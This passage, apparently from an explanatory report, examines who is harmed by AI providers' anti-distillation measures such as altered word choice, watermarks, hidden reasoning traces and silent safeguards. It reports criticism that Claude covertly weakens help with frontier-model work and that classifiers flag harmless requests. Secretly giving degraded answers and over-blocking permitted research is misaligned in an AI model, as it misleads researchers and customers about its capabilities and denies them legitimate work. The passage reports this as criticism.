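Which users are harmed most depends on the technique. Altering word choice can give any customer a wrong answer, including people who have never looked at a reasoning trace. A mild watermark affects everyone very slightly. Hiding traces affects casual users little and developers much more, especially those whose programs edit conversations. Large companies may be able to negotiate better access or pay engineers to adapt their software, while small firms may have to accept worse answers or higher bills.

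Researchers can still read the traces of open-weight models, but the strongest models, which are often the ones they most want to study, are closed. GPT-6.2 also no longer supports requests for token probabilities, which researchers can use to measure how certain a model is. OpenAI lists this as a technical change and does not connect it with distillation.

Secret safeguards are a particular problem for research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects that Anthropic silently limits Claude's help with frontier model development, whereas requests flagged for distillation go openly to an Opus model. It argues that Anthropic's classifiers have often flagged harmless requests, and that the line between developing frontier models and other AI research is blurry. A researcher who unknowingly received weakened answers could publish a wrong conclusion about what the model can do. Any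 secret change meant to harm student models could mislead researchers in the same way.

Providers also bear some of the cost. 许 reports that Anthropic said publicly it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose paid traffic amounted to trillions of tokens. Providers can also lose legitimate customers, like the Gemini user who came to consider DeepSeek-R1 more valuable. The risk of losing customers gives providers a commercial reason to fix problems for developers who spend a lot, but much less reason to do so for researchers, who usually spend little.
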